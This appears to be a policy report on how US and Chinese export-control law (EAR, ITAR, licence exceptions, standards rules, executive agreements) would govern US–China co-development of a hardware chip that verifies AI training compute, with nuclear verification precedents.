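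Suppose a Californian university and Tsinghua test how well different conductive meshes detect drilling. If they are free to publish, they can share their measurements as they go. A chip company then offers them a confidential file on the heat its AI chip gives off, so that they can test the meshes under realistic conditions. The exclusion covers the research results, but not controlled technology given to the researchers. If the file falls under 3E001, the company needs a licence before the Tsinghua team can see it.

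The company may check the draft paper for its own secrets and briefly delay publication to protect a patent. If a government sponsor keeps the right to block publication, the results stay outside the exclusion until the sponsor clears them. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's guidance, *fundamental research exclusion exemption*, adds that a project loses the exclusion if it accepts limits on its researchers' citizenship. Security agencies often want these restrictions, so their involvement could make a joint study harder to conduct.

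The fundamental research exclusion suits studies of counting methods or sensors better than the design of a finished chip. It grew out of a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, which contrasts fundamental research with industrial development, design and production. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) quotes the directive's principle that where national security requires control, "the mechanism for control is classification". The EAR's current definition doesn't repeat the contrast with industrial design, so a team that published everything could argue that its chip qualifies. Its legal position would be stronger if it posted the files publicly and relied on section 734.7.

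Wagner and Simon want more scientific cooperation with China, but even their proposal would probably exclude much of this work. They sort research fields into green, yellow and red. Green fields, such as standardisation, would stay open to everyone, while red fields would be classified or restricted to Americans. They base the red group largely on government lists of critical technologies, one of which includes semiconductors. Their scheme is voluntary, and they offer it for the research community to discuss.

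### Encryption code needs an extra check

Encryption source code posted online falls outside the EAR only if it also meets section 742.15(b). Since March 2021, that section has required a notice only for "non-standard cryptography". The EAR's definition covers proprietary or unpublished cryptographic functions, including algorithms and protocols that no recognised international standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published.

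AES and China's SM2, SM3 and SM4 are all standard cryptography, so a team could publish firmware that used them without notifying anyone. If the team invented its own protocol for encrypting the operation counts, it should email the code's web address or a copy of the code to BIS and the National Security Agency (NSA). The email is only a notice, so the team doesn't have to wait for an answer. If it sent a web address, it doesn't have to email again when it updates the code there.

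An American engineer who writes a fix for the AES firmware and sends it privately to a colleague in Shanghai is exporting controlled software, but if she posts it publicly first, her colleague can download it like anyone else. The compiled version, which runs on the chip, also falls outside the EAR if it is public and its source code meets the conditions.

Code that describes encryption circuits is harder to classify, because it is written like software but specifies hardware to be manufactured. If BIS treats it as technology under 5E002, publishing it under section 734.7 is enough to remove it from export controls, but if BIS treats it as encryption software, section 742.15(b) applies too. The classification makes no practical difference for standard algorithms. For a new algorithm, the team can send the notification email described in section 742.15(b) as a precaution.

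A foreign company that builds published encryption source code into its product does not have to count that code when it calculates the product's share of controlled American content. A Chinese maker of guarantee processors could therefore use the joint code without that code bringing its chips under the EAR.

Encryption source code printed in a book is outside the EAR, but the same code on a disk is outside only if it meets section 742.15(b). The rules also favored print in the 1990s, so supporters of PGP, an encryption program, exported its code on paper and scanned it abroad.

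### Military technology and confidential tests

The ITAR's exclusion for information in the "public domain" is narrower than the EAR's equivalent. According to *Resources for SRAs*, a University of South Florida guide, research counts as fundamental under the ITAR only if it is done at an accredited institution of higher learning in the United States. Under the EAR, research at a company's laboratory or an institute in Geneva could qualify. Distribution at a public conference also counts under the ITAR only if the conference is in the United States.

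The State Department has long maintained that people need its approval before they publish technical data about military items. A team that found tamper protection derived from missile technology in its drawings could not solve the problem by posting the drawings, because posting them could itself be a violation.

Both sets of rules give little help with results that a team has good reason to keep secret. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes this problem in tests of whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons. The testers often include foreign experts, so sharing controlled results within one office can be a deemed export. Confidential test results generally do not qualify as published or public-domain information. A model trained only on public data can also combine facts in a new way, and the combination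 may be controlled.

Attack testing on a chip has the same difficulty. A tester might combine three published techniques into a new attack. The worse the flaw it exposes, the stronger the reason to keep the results private until the designers fix it, but private results lose the exclusion. The parallel is imperfect, because information about weaponising a pathogen can fall under the ITAR, while a flaw in a civilian signing chip should stay under the EAR.

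In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", according to Bloomfield and his colleagues. They recommend clearer guidance and a narrow exception for such tests, but suggest limiting the exception to people from low-risk countries. A similar exception for chips would therefore not help Chinese testers.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

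OpenTitan shows how much of a security chip its designers can publish. Google and its partners announced the project in 2019, and lowRISC, a British non-profit company, manages it. The public files include the code for the processor and encryption circuits, the firmware and a large set of tests. American and Chinese engineers could review these files together and could also contribute improvements, as long as they posted them publicly.

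A factory needs more than OpenTitan's public code to make a chip. The code leaves out or replaces some parts that depend on the manufacturing process, such as memory blocks and analogue sensors, because factories and suppliers share the details under confidentiality agreements. A Chinese reviewer could therefore check the published logic thoroughly and still not know whether the finished chip matches it. To find out, she would need layout files or other evidence from production, which would not be published.

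Caliptra is closer to a guarantee processor inside an AI chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed this open-source security block for data-centre chips, including AI chips. It checks a chip's firmware when the chip starts and signs a record of the result. It doesn't count training operations, but a joint team could add a counter to the published design.

The team could share its modified block with a Chinese AI-chip maker by publishing it, even if the maker was on the Entity List. It would be harder to help the maker get it working inside a particular chip. If a Huawei engineer asked how to connect the block to an Ascend chip's memory, an American could point him to the public integration guide, but would need a licence to give him new, private advice. BIS's warning about Ascend chips would be a further obstacle to giving that advice.

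In both projects, the engineers can publish the logic because its security does not depend on secrecy. A detailed drawing of an enclosure, however, may show an attacker where to drill. The law would let a team publish most civilian enclosure designs, but the team might sensibly decide not to, and it could not take back any drawings it had published.

### Writing a standard with listed companies in the room

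After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, many American companies no longer knew what they could say at standards meetings that Huawei attended. According to a July 2024 BIS rule (Federal Register, 2024), companies stopped sharing technical information, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. BIS tried a temporary licence for work on 5G mobile networks, then a 2020 rule for Huawei and a 2022 rule that covered more listed companies, but businesses told BIS that these were still too narrow.

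The 2024 rule removed qualifying releases from the EAR, so they can go to military end users as well as companies on the Entity List. BIS reasoned that the United States would lose more by giving up its influence over standards than by letting listed companies see some low-level technology.

As the rule stood in April 2026, a release has to meet two conditions. The standard must be published, or the participants must intend to publish it. And the technology or software must belong to one of these groups:

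- EAR99 items
- items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, such as the 3E991 designs for a signing-only processor
- specified 5D002 software and 5E002 technology for cryptographic functions
- certain satellite items, which BIS added in October 2024.

The rule does not cover 3E001 technology for AI chips or 3E905 technology for gate-all-around transistors. The encryption group is limited to ordinary cryptographic products under 5A002, so it excludes technology for the specially shielded enclosures in 5A003 and the key-extraction tools in 5A004.

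The 2024 rule could cover a verification standard even if an agreement between the two governments made it compulsory, because BIS deleted earlier wording that limited the rule to voluntary standards. The rule also allows a fee or membership requirement for access to the standard, provided that any interested member of the public can pay or join. It would not cover a standard that the two governments kept to themselves.

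The work can take place outside a recognised standards body. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”* notes that BIS looks at the nature of the activity rather than of the organisation. It suggests that participants record their intention to publish, for example in meeting minutes. Such a record matters because engineers often discuss ideas that never reach the final standard.

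#### Does designing the chip count as standards work?

The rule covers adopting, applying and "implementing" a standard as well as drafting it. A lawyer could therefore argue that two companies designing a guarantee processor to a public standard may privately exchange all of its encryption circuits. The permitted technology includes technology for developing cryptographic functions, which supports the argument.

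BIS would probably reject that broad reading. It wrote the rule so that Americans could take part in standards work, and it described the permitted releases as limited. If building a product to a standard were enough, almost any maker of AES chips could escape the encryption controls by citing the AES standard. The team could ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but under Part 734 nobody may rely on such an opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

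Using the rule for compatibility tests has better support. Companies told BIS about "plugfests", where competitors privately connect unreleased products and exchange just enough information to find out why they don't work together. BIS said it agreed with most of the comments in that group, and the Linux Foundation takes this as approval of plugfests. Engineers could test an American guarantee processor with a Chinese network card this way and discuss why a certificate failed to arrive. Sending the processor to China would still require any applicable licence.

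#### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

RISC-V is a public specification of the instructions a processor can execute. Anyone can design a processor to it without seeing another company's circuits, and OpenTitan and Caliptra both use it. The body that maintains it began as an American foundation in 2015 and became a Swiss association, RISC-V International, in 2020. Its chief executive said that members outside the United States had worried about political disruption. Huawei, Alibaba and the Institute of Computing Technology have all been members.

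The instruction set is outside the EAR because it is published. The association's move to Switzerland did not take American technology outside the EAR, so an American member who privately sent a Chinese member an unpublished processor design would be in the same legal position whether the association was based in Zurich or California.

Political pressure also continued after the move. In October 2023, members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to act on China's use of RISC-V. Some proposed requiring Americans to get a licence before working on it with Chinese organisations. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was studying the risks. BIS's April 2026 text contains no special rule for RISC-V, so the exclusions for published technology and standards work still apply to it.

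A joint verification chip might attract the same criticism. BIS could narrow its exclusions by changing its regulations, though a ban on publishing would face a challenge on free-speech grounds. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, holding that requiring a licence before publishing encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again. Requiring a licence for private work with Chinese engineers would probably be easier to defend than banning the posting of code.

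#### How TPM 2.0 made room for Chinese algorithms

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security chip or equivalent firmware found in most modern PCs. It stores cryptographic keys and signs records of the software a computer loaded at startup. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, writes the standard. Version 1.2 relied on RSA for signatures and SHA-1 for fingerprinting data. China restricted foreign cryptography and developed its own module with Chinese algorithms, so manufacturers faced two incompatible designs.

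TPM 2.0 made the cryptographic algorithms replaceable. Each algorithm has a number in a public registry, and a command includes the number of the one it needs. Software can use the same command to request a signature with SM2 or with a Western method. A single chip can also keep two records of the software it has checked, one with SHA-256 and one with China's SM3. China was one reason for the change. Another was that researchers had found weaknesses in SHA-1, and the Trusted Computing Group wanted to be able to replace old algorithms. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted TPM 2.0 in 2015 with China's support.

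A verification standard could number its signature methods as TPM 2.0 does, which would suit a chip that signs each certificate twice. TPM 2.0 is a weaker precedent for the rest of co-development. It specifies how a chip should respond to commands, so manufacturers can keep their circuits secret from one another, but a government relying on a verification chip would want to inspect its circuits. Most of the TPM work also took place before Huawei's listing, so it did not test the present American rules.

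### A public processor with private parts

Suppose a joint team publishes the guarantee processor's code and the standard it follows, but keeps private any unrepaired flaws, the manufacturing files and the details of how the processor connects to a leading AI chip. The private files do not bring the published ones back under the EAR, but the team has to classify each private exchange under the usual rules. An exchange that no exclusion covers does not always need a licence, as the table shows.

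| What an American engineer shares | Does an exclusion apply? | Licence for an ordinary Chinese university | Licence for Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published code, and reasons given in the public notes | Yes | No | No |
| New private advice on the signing logic | No, unless it is for standards work | Usually no | Yes |
| Encryption firmware that nobody has posted yet | No, unless it is for standards work | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes |
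| A flaw in the draft standard | Probably, as standards work | No | Probably no |
| An unrepaired flaw in one prototype | Usually no | Often no; likely if it reveals controlled encryption or key-extraction methods | Likely if it reveals technology |
| Manufacturing files | No | Usually no for a simple 28-nanometre signing chip; likely for advanced processes | Yes |
| Unpublished AI-chip interfaces | No | Yes for most useful detail | Yes |
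| A working prototype | No | Usually no if it only signs; a licence or exception if it encrypts | Yes |

The two rows on flaws differ because the standards rule covers flaws in a standard more easily than flaws in one product. If the certificate format lets a cheat submit last month's count again, the engineers have to revise the standard, and discussing the flaw is part of that work. If a prototype leaks its key when someone lowers its voltage, the standard may still be sound. The Linux Foundation reads BIS's 2024 comments as accepting that companies may share information about security flaws related to a standard. Applying that reading to every weakness in a particular chip would stretch it.

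The testers could instead try to rely on the research exclusion by promising to publish every flaw after 90 days, but whether it applies depends on whether the delay is voluntary. If they choose to wait while the designers make repairs, and nobody can stop them from publishing sooner, they can argue that the results are still research they intend to publish. A signed agreement to keep quiet for 90 days is a restriction, and the results would probably qualify only when it ended. Both governments would probably insist on such an agreement, which would deny the testers the exclusion during the weeks when they most needed to exchange results. Even if the exclusion applied, Chinese law might stop the Chinese half of the team from replying.

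The manufacturing files are easier to deal with if the chip is a simple, signing-only processor, because keeping its layout private creates few legal problems. The team could publish some layouts, but it would often need the factory's consent, because layouts contain parts that belong to the factory or its suppliers.

The AI-chip interfaces are the largest gap, because neither the standards rule nor the research exclusion covers them and the chip's maker is unlikely to publish them. A Chinese reviewer could verify every line of the public processor's design and still not know whether the AI chip reports its work accurately. Checking that would require files that an American company could show her only with a licence.

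## What licence, exception or agreement could authorise the rest?

BIS could license the company to show the Chinese reviewer those interface files, but its policy is to presume refusal. Because the policy is a regulation, BIS can change it without a vote in Congress, as it did in January 2026 when it relaxed part of the policy for finished AI chips. If the two governments signed an agreement, an existing licence exception for joint government programmes might cover most of the work, including the interface files. Military technology would need a decision by the president, and only Congress can remove some of the conditions on public money. The US government could withdraw most of these permissions without notice, and Chinese engineers would need separate permission from their own government.

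### An individual licence

A company applies online to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and describes the item, the recipient and the intended use. For technology, it adds a letter explaining what information it will share, where the work will take place and how the recipient will protect the files. According to BIS's *Review of license applications by BIS and other government agencies and departments*, the bureau also considers how reliable each party is and any available intelligence. The Defense, Energy and State departments can review any application. The regulation also gives this right to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which might have argued for a verification chip, but the State Department absorbed that agency in 1999.

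Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications*, the government has 90 calendar days to decide an application or refer it to the president. The other departments normally have 30 of those days to recommend a decision. If they disagree, a committee considers the case and its chair, a Commerce official, decides. The Pentagon, like any other department that objects, cannot veto a licence to share a file with a Chinese engineer, but it can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members and finally to the president for a decision.

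The 90 days exclude some delays, such as time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions, and recent reviews have often taken much longer. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) describes an August survey by the US-China Business Council in which 95 per cent of companies reported delays. Global Times' *Backlash against US export licensing shows futility of containing China*, a Chinese state-media editorial, reports that 31 per cent of companies in the same survey had waited one to two years for licences for Chinese customers. The survey is a poor guide to the average wait because it covered only 31 firms and the council represents companies that want to sell to China. But one current and two former BIS employees told NPR, whose report WXXI carried, that the head of BIS was personally screening every application.

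The chances of approval depend on the item and the recipient:

- BIS and the other agencies review unpublished encryption files for a civilian university case by case, considering national security and foreign policy.
- They also review most other national-security items for civilian users in China case by case, and ask mainly whether the export would make a material contribution to China's military capabilities.
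- If a simple chip needs a licence only because it is going into a Chinese supercomputer, BIS reviews the application case by case when a foreign-made item outside the rule does the same job. A signing-only guarantee processor might qualify, since Chinese companies make security chips too.
- BIS presumes that it will deny applications to share unpublished technology for a leading AI chip.
- It usually presumes the same for partners on the Entity List. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS granted these companies only 16 new licences from the second to the fourth quarter of 2025.

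An applicant facing a presumption of denial can still argue that its case is unusual, and a letter of support from the secretary of state would help.

Licences normally last four years and have conditions. For the encryption circuits, BIS might let eight named reviewers at Tsinghua read the files on one computer and forbid them to pass anything on. If the engineers changed the design substantially, the company might need a new licence. Five successive licence reviews would take about 15 months at 90 days each, or five years at a year each. The company could apply at the start for a broader class of files, but the agencies would have more to object to.

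BIS would also want to check what happened to any prototypes. Mondaq reports 1,786 post-shipment checks in the 2025 fiscal year and 54 pre-licence checks. BIS carries out such checks in China under a 2004 understanding with the Ministry of Commerce. Since 2022 its policy has been to add a company to the Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and exporters cannot use licence exceptions for parties on that list. If a Chinese ministry delayed a check, a Chinese university could therefore lose access to parts that American partners had been sending without individual licences.

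BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. In May 2024 it revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell certain chips to Huawei. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR, exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court.

The Chinese engineers would need their own licences before sending back controlled comments or improvements. For dual-use items, the Ministry of Commerce can issue a single licence, lasting up to a year, or a general licence for repeated exports, lasting up to three years. A general licence would suit joint design better, but the company needs a good internal compliance system to get one. An American licence does not guarantee that China will accept the hardware. In July 2025, after Washington said that Nvidia could resume sales of its H20 chip, China's internet regulator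 summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, and Chinese officials discouraged purchases.

### How BIS changed its policy on H200-class chips

Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would deny licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to an article on JD Supra. BIS put a new policy into force on 15 January 2026. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from having to publish a draft or invite comments first.

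The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them
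- the computing power of that product sent to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received
- military users and parties on the Entity List will not use the chips, even remotely
- an independent laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there, be free of Chinese control and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a representative sample of each batch to confirm the chips' speed, memory and connections. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

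A similar laboratory could check that a guarantee processor matched its licensed description. But confirming a chip's speed is much easier than finding a hidden flaw, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust a laboratory that BIS could disqualify at will. A joint project would probably need a laboratory on each side.

The January policy would help with test hardware but not with most joint design. It covers finished chips, so an American company could apply to send a Chinese laboratory an H200 for attack testing, but an application to explain the H200's unpublished interfaces would still face a presumption of denial. The policy also applies only to products already on sale in the United States. A new AI chip with a built-in guarantee processor would fail that condition, and its limit for exports to China, set at half of US sales, would be zero. The policy also covers only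 exports from the United States to users in China. Shipping an H200 directly from Taiwan to Beijing, or from California to a Chinese-owned laboratory in Geneva, would still face a presumption of denial.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026. The records come from a House committee and mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show whether any chips arrived.

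If the White House wanted a verification chip, BIS could write a comparable policy for interface files a government project needed. A later administration could restore the presumption of denial just as quickly.

### What the rules allow nuclear and chemical inspectors

The encryption licence exception, ENC, could let the project make some transfers without applying for a licence each time. A company that submits an ordinary encryption chip for classification can generally send it to China after 30 days, although the terms are stricter for chips customised for a government. ENC does not cover transfers of unpublished encryption technology to an outside partner in China.

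License Exception GOV covers official work by governments and some international bodies. As of June 2026, the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* has separate provisions for two inspectorates.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. A US licence exception lets an American manufacturer ship a radiation detector to the agency in Vienna without an individual licence, and the agency can then take it to a reactor in any country. The agency must keep control of the detector or otherwise safeguard it, and return it to one of its offices when it becomes obsolete. The exception covers equipment and software but not technology, and it excludes controlled encryption items.

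The exception is broader for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It lets exporters send the organisation technology for operating, maintaining and repairing its equipment, and for training its inspectors. It also covers controlled technology that inspectors see or hear about at an inspection site. A Chinese inspector can therefore tour an American chemical plant and question its engineers without their answers counting as unlicensed exports.

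That is close to what a chip reviewer would need, but neither provision covers technology for designing the inspection equipment. They also exclude AI chips in China. According to the eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, exporters sending advanced AI chips or their technology to China can use only the part of GOV that concerns the US government. The part for "cooperating governments" excludes China and any intergovernmental body that has China as a member.

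BIS could write a new provision for an AI verification body. The table compares what that provision would have to specify with what the two existing provisions specify.

| Subject | IAEA | OPCW | A possible AI verification body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | None | Operation, maintenance, repair, training and what inspectors learn on site | Also design, attack testing and selected AI-chip interfaces |
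| Encryption items | Excluded | Not specifically excluded | Included, since the chip signs and may encrypt |
| Places | Offices in Vienna, Toronto, Tokyo and Luxembourg (for its European counterpart), then any country | Headquarters in The Hague and inspection sites | Named laboratories, factories and data centres |
| People | The agency and its contractors | Inspection teams, including foreign nationals | Named staff, with rules for those on loan from Chinese institutions |
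| Leading AI chips in China | Not covered | Not covered | A fixed number for testing and inspection |
| Safeguards | The agency keeps control and returns obsolete items | "Effective control" and protection of business secrets | Access logs, return or destruction of devices, and rules on who learns of a flaw |

The exception's provisions on people need the most careful drafting. If the body borrowed a chip designer from a listed Chinese institute, BIS would have to decide whether the designer could report back to the institute. BIS would also have to state that the exception applies despite the rules on the Entity List, military end users and supercomputers, which can require a licence even for a simple signing chip.

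BIS can revoke any licence exception without notice and order a shipment already in transit to return. Holland & Knight report that in November 2026 it removed two exceptions for AI chips and an authorisation for approved data centres. A new provision could give the body 90 days to finish its tests and collect its devices, but BIS could amend that provision too.

### Government programmes under the existing exception

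The US government part of GOV may already cover a joint chip, if the two governments agree to build one. It permits exports that support a US government "cooperative program, project, agreement, or arrangement" with a foreign government, including transfers of technology. The main conditions are:

1. The agreement is in force, or the arrangement is in operation.
2. The law authorises the programme and the president controls it by other means.
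3. The head of the responsible US agency authorises the exporter in writing, and lists the items, the recipients and any limits on releasing technology.
4. The exporter has a contract with a US agency to provide the items.

The provision excludes items that BIS controls because of chemical or biological weapons, but not China, encryption items or AI chips. BIS specifically kept this part of GOV available for AI-chip technology going to China. So if the Energy Department ran the programme, the secretary of energy could in principle authorise a contracted American chip company to show its interface files to a Chinese institute without an individual BIS licence.

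There seems to be no public example of an agency using the provision for chip work with China, and BIS might read it more narrowly. According to the regulation, BIS made a special determination that one kind of NASA agreement meets the condition on legal authority and presidential control. A chip programme would be safer getting a similar determination in writing before anyone sends a file.

The provision would also not cover some work. A company paid by a charity would lack the required contract with a US agency. The Entity List and some end-use rules separately limit licence exceptions, so the programme might still need individual licences for Huawei or for a military data centre. The agency could withdraw its written authorisation, and BIS could revoke the exception.

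China has no obvious equivalent for technology, but its 2024 dual-use regulations let exporters register instead of applying for a licence when they send equipment abroad for testing and bring it back within a reasonable time. A Chinese prototype could go to an American laboratory and back under this rule. Separate registration requirements may also apply. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the Ministry of Commerce is adding 40 products, some of them in AI, to a list that requires registration before export. For design files, the ministry would have to license the Chinese side or write a new rule.

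### What can the president do without Congress?

The Export Control Reform Act gives the president authority over exports, which he exercises through his cabinet. GovInfo's *Administration of export controls*, the relevant part of the US Code, names the secretaries of commerce, defence, state and energy and the director of national intelligence. The president can therefore settle a dispute between them or tell BIS to write a rule.

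In a recent example, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November 2026 rule on data centres and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the announcement as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule. The law firm also doubts that BIS had statutory authority for every part of it, since Congress had not passed a bill on the subject that BIS had supported. A rule that relaxed controls for a verification chip would be legally safer, because the Act mostly allows the president to impose controls without requiring him to. The Act does, however, require a licence to send technologies that Commerce has identified as "emerging" to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

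#### Military technology

If the chip included ITAR technology, the president would first have to lift the post-Tiananmen suspension of munitions licences under section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for 1990 and 1991. This requires a report to Congress that either China has made specified political reforms or ending the suspension is in the US national interest. Presidents have used the national-interest ground for one project at a time, mostly to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites.

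Even with the waiver, an export still needs the State Department to make an exception to its policy of denial and approve a licence or a technical assistance agreement, which covers advice as well as drawings. In February 1998 President Clinton signed a waiver for ChinaSat 8, a satellite that Loral was building for a Chinese customer. The Justice Department was then investigating Loral over the Intelsat 708 review, and Congress heavily criticised the decision. The satellite never went to China, and another company eventually launched it on a European rocket.

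If the team wanted to use tamper protection from a missile, the president might also have to certify to Congress 15 days in advance that the export would not measurably improve China's missiles or space rockets. Using only civilian parts would avoid all of this.

In China, the authorities that control military exports answer to the State Council and the Central Military Commission. Only companies with a special right may export military products, so a university that developed a military-grade enclosure could not apply for a licence and send the drawings itself.

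#### Could an agreement override the export rules?

An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president makes without Senate approval. The president can have BIS change the EAR or issue the necessary licences, so the agreement itself would not need to override the regulations. Until BIS does so, a company that sends controlled files to Beijing could be breaking the law, even if the agreement has been signed.

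The president cannot override a statute with an executive agreement made on his own authority. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce such an agreement with Canada on potato exports because the president had bypassed a procedure set by Congress. An agreement on chips could free a privately funded chip designer and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with China, but it could not exempt a factory from the CHIPS Act's ban on joint research or the White House science office from the Wolf Amendment.

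A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. It ranks equally with a statute, so a later treaty can override an earlier law, but only if courts can apply it directly. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that many treaties have no such effect until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law for inspecting American companies until October 1998. For a chip project, an ordinary law approving the agreement and listing the statutes that would not apply to it would be simpler. If the agreement also limited American weapons in a militarily significant way, a 1961 law would probably require either a treaty or an act of Congress.

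Later presidents can withdraw from executive agreements, and in practice from treaties too. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. A law authorising the project would last longer, but Congress could repeal it or stop funding the work.

China's 1990 law on making treaties similarly lets the State Council approve many agreements but requires the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to ratify those whose terms differ from Chinese laws. An agreement would therefore probably need ratification if it let inspectors send protected data to a US agency without the approval that the Data Security Law requires. Three ministries wrote the rules that restrict telling foreign testers about an unrepaired flaw, so those ministries could themselves make an exception for the joint team.

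### What earlier verification agreements permitted

The United States has exchanged sensitive information with rivals for nuclear verification under specially negotiated arrangements. Four attempts show how much legal permission a joint verification project needs and how much that permission alone can achieve.

#### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it at the time. American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately from a distance. In 1988 the two governments agreed to try out their measurement methods at each other's test sites. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September.

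The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed and shortened the cable. Instruments recorded the cable's length over time, and scientists used this record to calculate the speed of the shock wave and then the size of the explosion. Because measurements so close to the bomb could also reveal something about its design, the verification rules the countries signed in 1990 let the host interrupt the signal to protect that information. The inspecting side supplied duplicate sets of equipment so the host could use one and examine the other. The treaty entered into force that December.

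The governments needed permission to move people and instruments for this experiment, but each side had designed its own equipment. A chip project could also use duplicate sets. Each side would deliver more guarantee processors than it needed, and the other would choose which to install and which to take apart. Taking them apart would reveal a good deal about the hardware without either side handing over its design files.

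#### A new law and no agreement

The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear-weapon information under a separate system from ordinary classification. In 1994 Congress amended the Act to let the president approve exchanging some of this information with Russia to verify arms reductions. The two governments still had to agree on how each would protect the other's secrets. The United States proposed an agreement in 1995, but Russia broke off the talks later that year without one.

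Congress had removed the main American legal obstacle, but the exchange still did not happen. A law authorising a joint chip could fail the same way if Chinese security agencies refused to let their engineers take part. The comparison has limits, because the nuclear talks concerned information about weapons, while a team can design a guarantee processor without exchanging military secrets.

#### The Trilateral Initiative

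From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. The IAEA needed to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium, but the shape and exact composition of the contents were secret. American and Russian experts developed measuring equipment with an "information barrier", which kept the detailed measurements inside the device and showed inspectors only a green or red light.

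In one version, the device checked whether a container held more than 2 kilograms of plutonium and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. If a container held 3.2 kilograms with a ratio of 0.06, the IAEA's inspectors would see green lights but would not see either figure. They therefore never had to receive the classified data. A verification chip that certifies only that training stayed under a limit works on the same principle.

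The initiative is probably the closest precedent for co-development, because specialists from rival countries worked on the same measuring device. They had to convince the host that the device could not leak secrets, and convince the inspectors that the host could not fake a passing result. Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov later built a prototype under contract to American laboratories and demonstrated it in 2009. But neither country signed an agreement to submit its plutonium to the system, so no inspector has relied on the device in a real verification.

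#### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

In the mid-1990s Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began exchanges with Chinese nuclear laboratories, with both governments' approval. The scientists discussed arms-control verification, export controls and ways to protect nuclear material. In July 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding and accounting for such material. The programme covered only unclassified subjects, so the Americans did not need an agreement on exchanging secrets.

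The exchanges stopped after Christopher Cox's House committee published its findings in May 1999. The committee, which had also investigated the Intelsat 708 review, accused China of stealing design information about several American nuclear warheads and warned that Chinese intelligence could exploit scientific visits. Experts at Stanford University disputed much of the report's technical reasoning, but Congress tightened the rules on foreign visitors to the laboratories. After the accusations, Chinese institutions also had little interest in continuing.

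The two governments later resumed some work on nuclear security through official channels. In 2016 they opened a training centre in Beijing, with equipment supplied by the United States and a building paid for by China. Protecting nuclear material from thieves is easier to defend in Congress than arms-control research between weapons scientists, because neither side has to reveal how its weapons work. A verification chip would fall between the two, because its signing logic could be entirely public but its designers would need to discuss how a government might cheat.

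## Can the work be divided so that less has to be licensed?

Engineers can avoid most of the licences if they exchange finished devices instead of design files, or if they monitor a data centre from outside its AI chips. Either way, each government has less evidence that the other's hardware works as claimed. Moving a joint project to a neutral country reduces the need for licences much less than one might expect, because American and Chinese law still apply to the files and engineers there.

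### Counting the exchanges

Suppose a secure processor records the code loaded onto a training cluster. Whenever the operator loads a program, the processor computes the program's digital fingerprint, adds it to a log and signs the log. An inspector later fingerprints the programs the operator has declared and compares those fingerprints with the log. If the log has 400 entries and the declared programs match only 398, the operator has to explain the other two.

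Designing this processor together would require about twelve kinds of exchange between engineers. The table shows which government would have to license each exchange under joint design and under four other arrangements. A dash means the arrangement does not need that exchange.

| Exchange | Joint design | Separate national processors | Two processors that must agree | Devices outside the AI chip | Neutral laboratory |
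|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and log format | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| American processor logic and the reasons for it | Neither | – | – | – | Neither |
| Chinese processor logic and the reasons for it | China | – | – | – | China |
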